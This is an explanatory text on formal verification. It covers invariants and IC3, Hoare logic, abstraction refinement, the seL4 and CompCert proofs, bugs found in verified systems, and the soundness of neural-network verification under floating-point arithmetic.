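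An algorithm called IC3, or *property directed reachability*, builds the strengthening from counterexamples to induction. *CIll* (2026) describes it as maintaining a sequence of conditions F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called *frames*, where Fᵢ includes every state reachable within i steps and perhaps others. On the tank, F₀ is the start state (3,0), and F₁ can begin as the requirement 3 ≤ x ≤ 7. IC3 then proceeds roughly like this:

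1. It asks whether any state in F₁ can step outside the requirement, and finds (7,0).
2. It asks whether (7,0) is reachable in one step from F₀. It isn't, since (3,0) leads only to (4,0), so IC3 excludes (7,0) from F₁.
3. It tries to exclude more than this one state. "Level 7 while filling" can be widened to "level 7 in either mode", because no step from F₀ leads there either. F₁ is now 3 ≤ x ≤ 6.
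4. It checks whether a step from F₁ can ever lead to level 7. None can, so level 7 is excluded from F₂ as well. F₁ and F₂ are now equal, which makes F₁ an inductive invariant.

If (7,0) had been reachable from F₀, IC3 would have found a real error trace. *Property Directed Reachability for Generalized Petri Nets* (2022) recommends this method for proving invariants, where bounded checking may do poorly, and recommends bounded checking for finding counterexamples.

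Some researchers now use language models to help search for invariants, as in *CIll* and *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026). A checker can test the conditions on a candidate wherever it comes from, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but can't make a false property look proved.

### Where the program text asks for an invariant

Programmers used invariants to prove properties of programs long before model checking existed. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces the idea to papers by Alan Turing in 1949, Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969.

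In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) attached a statement to every connection in a flowchart. For each command, he required a proof that if the statement on the way in is true, the statement on the way out is true afterwards. A machine could calculate most of these statements from their neighbours, so a programmer has to supply only those at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop.

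Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied the same idea to program text. He wrote P {c} R to mean that if P is true before the command c, then R is true when c finishes. His rule for loops is:

if P ∧ b {c} P, then P {while b do c} ¬b ∧ P

Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets r to x and q to 0, and then, while y ≤ r, subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant P is x = r + y × q. For 17 divided by 5, the pair (r, q) goes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3), and r + 5q is 17 each time. When the loop ends, r is less than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder.

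In the tank controller, b is "true", so the premise of the rule is that one pass through the loop body preserves P, which is the second condition for an inductive invariant. Hoare's assignment rule then shows from the program text why 3 ≤ x ≤ 7 fails. For 3 ≤ x ≤ 7 to hold after x := x + 1, the condition 3 ≤ x + 1 ≤ 7 must hold before it, so x must be between 2 and 6. The program reaches this assignment only when x is not 6, so x can be 3, 4, 5 or 7, and 7 is too large. With 3 ≤ x ≤ 6 as the invariant, x must be between 2 and 5 before the assignment, and its possible values are 3, 4 and 5, which are all in that range.

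The conclusion of the loop rule doesn't help with the tank, because it describes the state after the loop ends, and the tank's loop never ends. Even for programs meant to finish, Hoare's notation only covers what happens if they do. If y is 0 in the division program, the loop keeps subtracting 0 forever, but the proof is still valid.

Floyd proved termination separately, by finding a quantity that every step decreases and that can't decrease forever. The same technique proves that the tank always gets back to level 6. While filling, the number of passes still needed is 6 − x. While draining at a level below 6, it is x + 1, made up of x − 3 passes to reach level 3, one to change mode and three to fill. Each pass reduces this number by one until the level is 6. The argument works from any state with 3 ≤ x ≤ 6, so it also proves G F full without searching for cycles.

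Clarke and colleagues say that Floyd and Hoare's approach works well for small programs, but that proofs for large ones are too hard to construct by hand. They say model checking succeeded partly because it is automated and partly because it is useful for finding bugs, "since most programs are wrong". Dijkstra called model checking "an acceptable crutch".

### What no verifier can decide

A finite system has finitely many states, so a search always ends, at least in principle. Plotkin's language has whole numbers without an upper limit, and for such programs no algorithm can settle every question. Take any program c that doesn't use x, and consider:

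x := 3; c; x := 8

This program violates 3 ≤ x ≤ 7 exactly when c finishes. An algorithm that could decide the requirement for every program could therefore decide whether any given program finishes. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property in the class it handles. For programs in general, no verifier can be both. Designers usually keep soundness and accept that the tool sometimes runs out of time or returns "unknown".

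This is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. Floyd acknowledged that some useful programs, such as automatic theorem provers, would lose much of their power if they had to be guaranteed to finish, but he added that most correct programs can be proved to terminate. Programmers usually have a reason for believing that a loop works, and that reason often contains the invariant. When a tool fails to find the invariant, they can write it into the program for the tool to check, simplify the loop, or limit the sizes of the data so that the search becomes finite. They can also replace the program with a simpler system that includes all its behaviour, which makes the question easier to answer but can produce false alarms.

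## Abstraction, refinement and what a proof takes on trust

The usual way to show that a simpler system includes everything a program can do is to compare the two one step at a time.

### Matching steps

Call the detailed system C and the simpler one A. A *simulation relation* is a set of pairs (s, a), where s is a state of C and a is a state of A, that meets two conditions:

- Every start state of C forms a pair with some start state of A.
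- If (s, a) is a pair and C can step from s to s′, then A can step from a to some a′ such that (s′, a′) is also a pair. In labelled systems, both steps must have the same label.

Applying the second condition repeatedly gives a matching run of A for every run of C. A therefore allows every behaviour of C, so C is a *refinement* of A, and A is an *over-approximation* of C.

Suppose no bad state of C forms a pair with a good state of A. If C could reach a bad state, the matching run would take A to a bad state as well. So a proof that A never reaches a bad state also holds for C. A counterexample in A, however, may be a real bug in C or a false alarm, because A may have runs that match nothing in C.

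Refinement can also hold where no simulation relation exists. Suppose one control panel offers both "fill" and "drain" after someone presses a button, while on a second panel the press randomly makes only one of them available. Both panels have the traces press–fill and press–drain, so each refines the other. But the second can't simulate the first, because after the press it always lacks one of the two actions. A *bisimulation* is a pairing that is a simulation in both directions, so none exists for these panels. The difference matters for CTL requirements such as "after any press, draining is still possible", which only the first panel meets.

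### A false alarm on the tank

The tank's requirement distinguishes only three ranges of level: below 3, from 3 to 7, and above 7. With the two modes, this gives six abstract states. The abstraction has a step from one abstract state to another if some real state in the first can step to some real state in the second, so pairing each real state with its abstract state gives a simulation relation.

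The run starts at level 3 in filling mode, which is in the group "3 to 7, filling". Levels 3, 4 and 5 lead to levels in the same group, and level 6 leads to draining mode. Level 7 leads to 8, the step that ruled out 3 ≤ x ≤ 7 as an inductive invariant. The abstraction therefore has a step from "3 to 7, filling" to "above 7, filling", and a model checker reports an error trace containing that step.

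On the real program this trace can't happen, since the first pass takes the level from 3 to 4. The alarm arises because one group contains both level 3, where the run is, and level 7, where the bad step begins. Cutting the group at the program's own threshold separates them and gives three new groups: 3 to 5, 6, and 7. These are the abstract states that the controller can now reach:

| Abstract state | Possible next states |
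|---|---|
| 3 to 5, filling | 3 to 5, filling; 6, filling |
| 6, filling | 6, draining |
| 6, draining | 3 to 5, draining |
| 3 to 5, draining | 3 to 5, draining; 3 to 5, filling |

Neither level 7 nor any level outside the limits is among them, so the requirement holds. Splitting off level 7 alone would have been enough to prove this. Giving level 6 its own group also lets us prove that the controller changes mode after filling to 6.

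*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates this procedure. A tool builds a coarse abstraction and model-checks it. If the check succeeds, the proof carries over to the program. If it fails, the tool replays the error trace on the program and reports a bug if the replay works. Otherwise it finds the step where the replay breaks down, splits the group responsible and starts again. ("Refinement" here means making the abstraction finer.)

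With the mistyped threshold of 8 instead of 6, the tool could split off one more level after each false alarm until it found the trace 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, which does replay. On a program with infinitely many states, the splitting may never end.

The finer abstraction is still not enough to prove that the level keeps returning to 6, because it has a run that stays in "3 to 5, filling" forever, which the real tank can't do. A proof of this liveness property needs the fact that each pass adds a unit, and grouping the levels removes that fact.

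SLAM and BLAST, two model checkers for C programs, use this loop. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) credit them in *seL4* with showing automatically that device drivers use an operating system's functions correctly. Such tools could not yet handle a full description of what a realistic operating-system kernel does, so Klein and colleagues guided their own proof by hand.

### From specification to C

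seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware. Its proof connects three descriptions. The abstract specification defines the effect of each system call in logical terms. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third description is the C code. At the abstract level, for example, choosing which program runs next is a simple condition. The executable specification turns this into a search through queues ordered by priority, and the C code implements the queues.

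Klein and colleagues proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one. The C code therefore refines the abstract specification, because a C state can be paired with an abstract state whenever some state of the executable specification is paired with both. Any property of the abstract specification that can be stated in Hoare's notation also holds for the C code.

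The proof allows user programs to make any change to memory they can access, so the result covers buggy and malicious programs. It also shows that the kernel never crashes and that every system call finishes, provided that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code are correct.

Student projects and work on a second version of the kernel had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the refinement proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misread specifications or changes that someone had not made everywhere. For instance, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one place in the code tested for NULL instead. The team had found deeper mistakes earlier, when it compared the two specifications. In slides about the project, Heiser (2009) counts about 150 errors in the design and another 150 in the specification.

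Later changes took more proof work when they affected many invariants. Adding a system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and implement, and less than a week to prove. A new way for programs to answer messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke properties that other proofs relied on. Repairing the proofs took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

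### From C to machine code

The proof about seL4's C code doesn't carry over to the machine running it if the compiler makes a mistake. CompCert's proof covers the compilation step. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) requires only that if a source program S can't go wrong, every behaviour of the compiled program is also a behaviour of S. Requiring S and the compiled program to have exactly the same behaviours would be too strict, because C allows several evaluation orders and a compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a division whose result is never used, even if the division would have been by zero.

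This is refinement, and it preserves every specification that S satisfies. A compiled program can also satisfy one of those specifications without refining S. If the specification is "print a prime number" and S prints 7, a compiled program that prints 11 satisfies the specification but does not refine S.

Leroy proved the opposite direction first, that every behaviour of a safe S is also a behaviour of the compiled program, because that allows an easier proof by following S step by step. On its own, this would leave the compiled program free to do other things as well. But the machine code is deterministic: with a given environment, it has only one behaviour. S has at least one behaviour, and the compiled program shares it, so that must be the compiled program's only behaviour. (Leroy calls the direction from source to compiled code "forward simulation". Klein and colleagues use the same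 term for matching each step of the detailed system with a step of the abstract one.)

Source and machine steps rarely correspond one to one. One pass of the tank controller is a single step in the ring of eight states, but four steps in the program. Compilers split some steps and remove others. If a proof allowed any source step to match zero machine steps, a source program that runs forever could match a machine program that has stopped. Leroy rules this out with a quantity that must decrease whenever a source step matches no machine step, and that can't decrease forever. Floyd used the same idea to prove that programs finish.

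This proof covers CompCert's back end, which translates a simple C-like language into PowerPC assembly code through six intermediate languages. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) explains that CompCert's correctness theorem follows from a separate proof for each pass. In some passes, unproved code makes a decision, such as which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a proved checker then tests it. This method, *translation validation*, lets a compiler use complicated heuristics as long as the checker is right. The seL4 team later used it to extend their proof from C to the binary on some processors.

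The two projects' sizes and costs in 2009 were as follows. The number of verified lines in seL4 comes from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed the kernel.

| | seL4 | CompCert back end |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C (7,500 verified) and 600 of assembly | about 5,400 lines of Coq and 1,000 of Caml |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | about 37,000 lines of Coq, including the program |
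| Effort on the proof | about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 | about 2 person-years for the whole development |

Isabelle and Coq are different proof assistants, so the line counts are only roughly comparable, but in both projects the proof is several times the size of the program. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel built with the same methods to take eight person-years, including the proof. They put this at twice the estimated effort of building such a kernel in the usual way.

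### Testing what others had proved

Programs with proofs like these make good targets for testing, because any bug must come from something the proof left out. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program prints a single number that summarises its variables. If the same program prints different numbers under two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. This works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 cases where the standard lets compilers choose the behaviour.

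In three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs. They found 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. CompCert also had bugs. Six made it silently produce wrong code, all in a part of the front end that had no proof. One affected this comparison:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The right side is 0 or 1, so the comparison should always be true. But CompCert treated the comparison as unsigned, which turned −1 into the largest possible value and made the result false. The developers responded partly by extending the proof to C's rules for converting integers. Yang and colleagues also found two errors in the description of the PowerPC processor and a few crashes. In about six years of processor time spent looking for wrong-code errors, they found none of the optimiser bugs that turned up in every other compiler they tested.

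Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, tested the systems with faulty networks and file systems, and spent more than eight months searching for errors in the protocols that coordinate the servers. They found 16 bugs:

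| Where the bug lay | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |

None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, whereas one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs included 12 protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A verified component can violate a proved property only if there is a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the tools that hides it.

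They warn against comparing total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Three systems are also a small sample, and the study may have missed some bugs. In a mailing-list discussion, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Jones objected that the right comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't answer that, since it doesn't compare the resources each technique requires. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, report that people still disagree considerably about how practical such proofs are.

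### What remains to be trusted

All of these proofs are conditional on the correctness of the specification, the hardware model, the interface to unverified code, and the program that checks the proof. It is fair to require that a learned component's assumptions be explicit and that engineers can test them, but not to demand an unconditional guarantee, which ordinary software doesn't have either.

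A specification can be precise and still leave out something that users need. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests, so a request sent twice took effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. The developers agreed the gap existed but did not consider it a bug, since their definition of correct behaviour didn't include this guarantee. The other specification bug was a check in a Chapar example that repeated a condition the program had just tested, so it could never fail.

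One way to look for gaps in a specification is to break the program on purpose. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of code and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program passes, the specification may be incomplete. The tool was able to disable the handling of repeated requests in three IronFleet functions without failing verification, after an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third.

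Engineers sometimes verify only the design, as Amazon's did for DynamoDB, and the code can still differ from it. Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations* makes this point about programs based on Raft, a protocol that Verdi also uses. It adds that the published specification covers only the core of the protocol. Antithesis sells testing services, so it has an interest in finding such gaps.

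CompCert's two PowerPC errors came from its hardware model, which omitted one instruction's 16-bit limit on a number. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number that didn't fit, but the assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted. seL4's developers left the effects of some cache operations out of their model and relied on testing for these. Regehr, who worked on Csmith and later tested CompCert again, points out that confidence in CompCert depends on accurate formal models of both C and the processor.

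Most of the 16 bugs were at the interface to unverified code. Verdi's server treated each network read as a complete request and crashed when only part of one had arrived. It also emptied its old data file before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the saved data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the program used a connection that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could restore an old value after newer ones had replaced it.

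Proved code can still fail when the proof leaves out a resource. One function in Verdi, generated from verified code, called itself once for every entry in a list. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server helping it catch up. The function's logic was correct, but its proof assumed unlimited memory.

IronFleet's verification tools had a more alarming fault, in which two mistakes together let every program pass, including one that asserted "false". The script that ran the verifier stopped reading its output after the first message, which could report no errors even when the underlying prover had crashed. IronFleet's package also combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start.

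The fault was not in the part of the verifier that does the reasoning, and there are good ways to make that part trustworthy. Isabelle, which seL4's developers used, can write out its proofs for a small independent program to check. Simple tests can catch the other kind of mistake, for example by checking that the tools reject a false statement. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for all these weak points, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The seL4 project still tests its kernel, including code that its proof assumes is correct.

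Besides the limit on how much water people draw, the tank's proof assumes that the language rules match the compiled program's behavior, that the sensor reports the true level and that the inlet responds correctly to the controller. Replacing the hand-written controller with a network removes none of these assumptions, but it may add others.

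## What a trained network means as a program

A trained network's steps are as precisely defined as a written program's, and the rules of Plotkin's small language are almost enough to generate them.

### One step per layer

Take Bollig's two networks, one of which computes the larger of two numbers while the other only appears to. If Plotkin's language had decimal numbers and a built-in *relu*, the first network would be this program:

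```
h1 := relu( 1·x1 − 1·x2 );
h2 := relu( 0·x1 + 1·x2 );
h3 := relu( 0·x1 − 1·x2 );
y  := 1·h1 + 1·h2 − 1·h3 + 0
```

And the second would be this one:

```
h1 := relu(  0.33·x1 + 0.20·x2 );
h2 := relu( −0.10·x1 + 1.13·x2 );
h3 := relu(  1.03·x1 − 1.03·x2 );
y  := 0.24·h1 + 0.84·h2 + 0.97·h3 + 0.07
```

Both are *straight-line code*, a list of assignments with no loops. The Assign and Seq-2 rules generate every step, and anyone can work out the traces by hand. For the second network and Bollig's three sample inputs, they are:

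| x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output y | Larger input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 1.39 | 1.96 | 1.03 | 3.049 | 3 |
| 4, 9 | 3.12 | 9.77 | 0 | 9.026 | 9 |
| 4, 93 | 19.92 | 104.69 | 0 | 92.79 | 93 |

For larger networks it is more convenient to treat a whole layer as one step. A configuration ⟨k, z⟩ then consists of the number k of layers already computed and the list z of their latest results. There is a single rule:

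⟨k, z⟩ → ⟨k + 1, f(Az + b)⟩

where A, b and f are the weights, biases and activation function of layer k + 1. A network with 12 layers finishes after exactly 12 steps. It never gets stuck and never runs forever, so in these respects it is simpler than the tank controller. Bollig also proves that an algorithm can settle any question about a ReLU network that someone can state with linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over real numbers. No algorithm can do the same for programs with loops.

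*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) treats networks as ordinary programs. The researchers wrote 912 verification tasks as C files, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, each with its requirement as an assertion in the code. They then ran eight verifiers built for ordinary C programs. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The researchers knew the right answer for every task in advance, so the files had a definite meaning even when the tools failed to verify them.

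However, verifiers usually read networks in ONNX, an exchange format without a formal semantics. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that the ONNX documentation defines convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence: it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details of some operations, the documentation refers readers to other software. A working group has begun a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems. A formal semantics is possible in principle, since people have written one for C, a much larger language.

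### A text without parts

The two programs above differ only in their numbers. With more inputs and longer sums, the same text could detect cows. In the tank controller, by contrast, the test x = 6 is there to stop the filling, and a controller for a different machine would have different tests in a different order. A network's designers fix its text before training, and everything specific to the task ends up in the weights.

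This matters for proofs because Floyd's method attaches a statement to each point in a program. For the first network, a useful statement after the first layer is:

h1 is the amount by which x1 exceeds x2, or zero, and h2 − h3 = x2.

The last line therefore returns the maximum. The statement describes what each part does, and whoever chose the weights had a similar description in mind.

In the second network, it is also true at that point that h1 = relu(0.33·x1 + 0.20·x2), and similar equations hold for h2 and h3. These equations only repeat the code. Each part of a network has an exact contract in this sense, but splitting the proof into parts does not help if every contract is as complicated as the part it describes.

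Structural induction still works on layers. For example, we can prove that a ReLU layer never outputs a negative number, or bound how much a layer can magnify the difference between two inputs. Some verifiers depend on these facts. However, they concern the size of the numbers, and would look the same whether the network detects cows or controls a tank.

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call networks "semantically non-compositional" and put the contract around the whole network instead. Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide. The cross-wind changes by at most 1 per time unit, and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A network receives the current reading s′ and the previous reading s, and changes the car's sideways speed by c. Whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, it must guarantee:

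|c + 2s′ − s| < 1.25

The number 1.25 is chosen to keep the car on the road. If the car was at p and is now at p′, it would move to 2p′ − p if nothing changed. Its actual next position is 2p′ − p plus c and the change in the wind, which is at most 1. Using sensor readings in place of the true positions adds an error of at most 0.5 for 2p′ and 0.25 for p. The car's next distance from the middle of the road is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, so it stays on the road.

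Daggitt and colleagues left the network's contract to an automatic verifier and proved the rest by induction in Agda, a proof assistant. A road engineer could check the contract's purpose, and the contract doesn't refer to layers or weights. The difficulty is that the verifier then has to handle the network as a single block.

### Isn't compiled code just as bad?

Plenty of ordinary code is also hard to read. Optimising compilers rearrange commands and remove variables, and some tools generate parsers as large tables of numbers. A reader can learn about as little from such a file alone as from a table of weights.

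But the parser's table comes from a grammar, and the machine code comes from source code that still shows what each part is for. The seL4 team proved invariants about readable descriptions and carried the results down by refinement, so they did not have to discover invariants in the machine code. A trained network comes from training examples and a measure of error, with no readable program behind it. The examples and the error measure indicate what the network should do on those examples, but not how it should do it.

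The objection is right that unreadable code can still have a proof. But a proof needs a reason for each part of the program, and training doesn't supply one. This problem isn't specific to networks. If a program tried random instructions until one combination passed a set of tests, the result would be conventional machine code with no reason behind any of its parts. The first max network, by contrast, has a reason behind every weight. Researchers are trying to recover such reasons from trained weights, or to train networks in ways that build them in.

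According to Daggitt and colleagues, conventional software is also usually "at least morally (if not actually) correct" by the time someone verifies it, whereas networks often fail to learn the required property from data alone. A failed proof for the tank controller probably means that the invariant is too weak or that the program has a small bug. If a proof fails for a network, the property may be false, and the remedy may be more training with the property included in the measure of error.

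### What the second network is supposed to do

The first network's specification is easy to write: y = max(x1, x2) for all inputs. What should the second one's be?

The specification can't require the exact maximum, because the network returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2. "Within 0.05 of the maximum" fits the first two samples but not the third, which is off by 0.21. "Within 2% of the maximum" fits all three, but it fails for inputs 0 and 0, where the network returns 0.07 and the allowed error is zero.

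A weaker requirement is that the order of the inputs should not affect the output, as it does not affect a maximum. Bollig lists this among the properties one might want from a network. The network fails this too, since swapping 3 and 2 changes the output from 3.049 to 3.052, but few users would mind such a small difference.

In an exercise, Bollig asks whether the two networks count as equivalent, and what specification would express that. Under one of his example specifications, two networks are equivalent if they always give their highest score to the same output. That makes sense for image classifiers, which have one output per category. But each max network has only one output, which always has the highest score, so this definition makes all single-output networks equivalent.

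Neither the weights nor the sample outputs can settle the question. Suppose the water tank had two level sensors, and the network passed the higher reading to the controller. The sensors might only produce readings from 0 to 10, and the tank could tolerate some error ε, depending on how close to its limits it runs. The specification would then be:

if 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 10, then |N(x1, x2) − max(x1, x2)| ≤ ε

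where N(x1, x2) is the network's output. Both the range and the tolerance come from the tank. Checking the condition for a given ε requires an argument about every pair of readings, which is the job of the algorithms in the next section.

### Which numbers the proof is about

All the calculations so far used exact arithmetic. Computers usually store such numbers in *floating point*, as a fixed number of binary digits with an exponent, and round the result of each operation. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can store every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only every second one. Consider this sum:

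16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

In 32-bit floating point, evaluating 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0. The first sum should be 16,777,217, which the format can't store. That number lies halfway between two numbers the format can store, and the usual rounding rule picks 16,777,216. If the computer does the subtraction first and then adds the 1, the answer is 1. In the 64-bit format both orders give 1, but the same discrepancy appears when 2⁵³ replaces 16,777,216.

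A layer computes a sum like this for each output, often with hundreds of terms, and the one-step-per-layer rule does not specify the order of the additions. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. In some systems it varies from run to run. A layer can then have several possible next states for the same input, so the weights and the input determine the next state only if the order and the rounding are also fixed.

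Most verifiers nevertheless reason about real numbers, and a theorem about real numbers can be false for the program. Manino and colleagues give the example of the activation function SoftSign, which computes x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994.

Hand-written programs use floating point too, and a version of the tank controller with decimal levels would have the same problem. The gap is larger for networks because their sums are long and a library usually chooses the order in which the terms are added.

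### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

The organisers of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, have had to decide how to handle rounding. When two tools disagree, the one claiming a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it. Earlier competitions accepted inputs and outputs that missed the stated limits by a small amount. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, this tolerance changes the problem. If a requirement covers inputs up to 5 and the first violation occurs at 5.00005, a tool that reports the requirement as proven is correct, but under the old rule a tool that submits 5.00005 as a violation could also be correct.

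In 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input through the network with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, and checked the output. If the output violated the requirement exactly, the counterexample was correct and counted against any tool that had reported a proof. If the output only came within 0.0001 of a violation, the counterexample was classed as "correct with tolerance". The tool that submitted it still received full points, but tools that had reported a proof lost no points.

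For example, the requirement might be that the output stays below 9. A tool calculates 9.00001 for some input, but the organisers' run gives 8.99996. Under the 2026 rules, this result falls into the separate class. Ladner and colleagues admit that their rule is a compromise. Using the same software for every check makes the verdict repeatable, but when an output is this close to the limit, whether the counterexample is valid still depends on the implementation.

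### How much the gap matters

Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), had already found inputs that refuted the results of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues built networks that misbehave only on certain machines. They did this with a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. Its output depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and the rest of the network uses that output to determine its behavior.

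One such network for recognising handwritten digits classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together, on the same kind of graphics processor and with the same software. The researchers tested eight well-known verifiers, and all of them missed the network that reacts to precision. They also all missed a network that reacts to a rare order of additions, though no environment in the study triggered that reaction. Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier that is sound for the theoretical network can be unsound for the network as it runs.

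These networks were sabotaged, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof about a normally trained one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied both kinds of network, starting from a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions. For a given image, it certifies that every image within a distance ε gets the same classification. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for distances of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard distances, such as 0.3, he searched for images that would refute a certificate and found none.

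Murray then modified one of the networks by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a large number to a small one loses the small one's final digits, as in the three-number sum. The modified network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found another image within the standard distance that the network classified differently. In two other networks modified the same way, he found such images for 204 and 370 of the approved images.

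For normally trained networks in 32-bit arithmetic, a proof about real numbers is probably a good guide to how the program behaves. That the proof carries over to the program should still count as an assumption, like the hardware model in CompCert's proof, because the exact-arithmetic certifier could not distinguish the normal network from the sabotaged one.

### Closing the gap

The most direct remedy is to fix the order of additions and the rounding on the machine that runs the network, and to have the verifier use exactly the same order and rounding. Szász and colleagues prove that even a simple verification method is then sound for the running network. Libraries that always add in the same order exist, but *TAO* (2025) notes that such systems run slower and take more engineering effort.

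Murray instead keeps the proof about real numbers and calculates how far the floating-point network can stray from it. Let D be the largest possible distance between the two networks' results after a given layer. It starts at zero, because both receive the same input, and grows from layer to layer by the rule

new D = α × old D + β

Here α limits how much the layer can magnify an existing difference, and β limits the rounding error the layer adds. This is effectively a simulation relation, because it pairs a floating-point state with a real-number state if they are no more than D apart, and each step preserves the pairing. The calculation holds for any order of additions as long as no number becomes too large for the format, which Murray's program checks separately. The program certifies an image only if the winning category's lead is large enough to cover both the change in the image and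 the possible rounding error.

Under this stricter test, the share of certified images fell by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks. On the sixth, which classifies small colour photographs, it fell from 46% to 19%, and extra measurements in 64-bit arithmetic raised it to 33%. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified Python.

With 16-bit numbers, neither the method nor the existing verifier that Murray compared it with certified anything. This is a serious limitation because, as Manino and colleagues note, specialised hardware for neural networks may favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats.

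## Verifying one pass through a network

The specification for the second max network covers every pair of readings from 0 to 10, so a verifier must handle whole sets of inputs at once. A single pass has no loops, so verifying it requires no loop invariant.

### A set of inputs and a set of outputs

An *input-output query* consists of a network, a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. The network meets the requirement if every input in the set leads to an acceptable output. In Hoare's notation this is P {N} R, with the network N in place of the command.

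Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write out the usual form, in which each input and each output has a lower and an upper limit:

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, then cⱼ ≤ yⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every j

A query can also compare outputs with each other. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and five outputs. The smallest output determines the advice, so a query about the advice compares the outputs.

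The commonest kind of query is *local robustness*. It takes one input x, such as a photograph, and requires the network to give the same answer for every input x′ within a distance ε:

if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′)

For images, f(x) is the category the network chooses, and the distance is usually the largest change in any single number. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If ε is 1/255, each number can rise or fall by up to one step on the usual brightness scale. Counting only whole steps, that already allows 3^3,072 pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

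Alberti and colleagues explain that researchers concentrate on local robustness because it has an exact definition even for images or text, where it is often impossible to write down the right output. It may still not be the requirement that users need. Alberti and colleagues also warn that programs often rescale inputs before passing them to a network, and that the query usually omits this step. If the tank's software first divided both readings by 10, a proof for inputs from 0 to 10 would cover far more than the network ever receives, and a counterexample at 8 would be irrelevant because the network would never receive that input.

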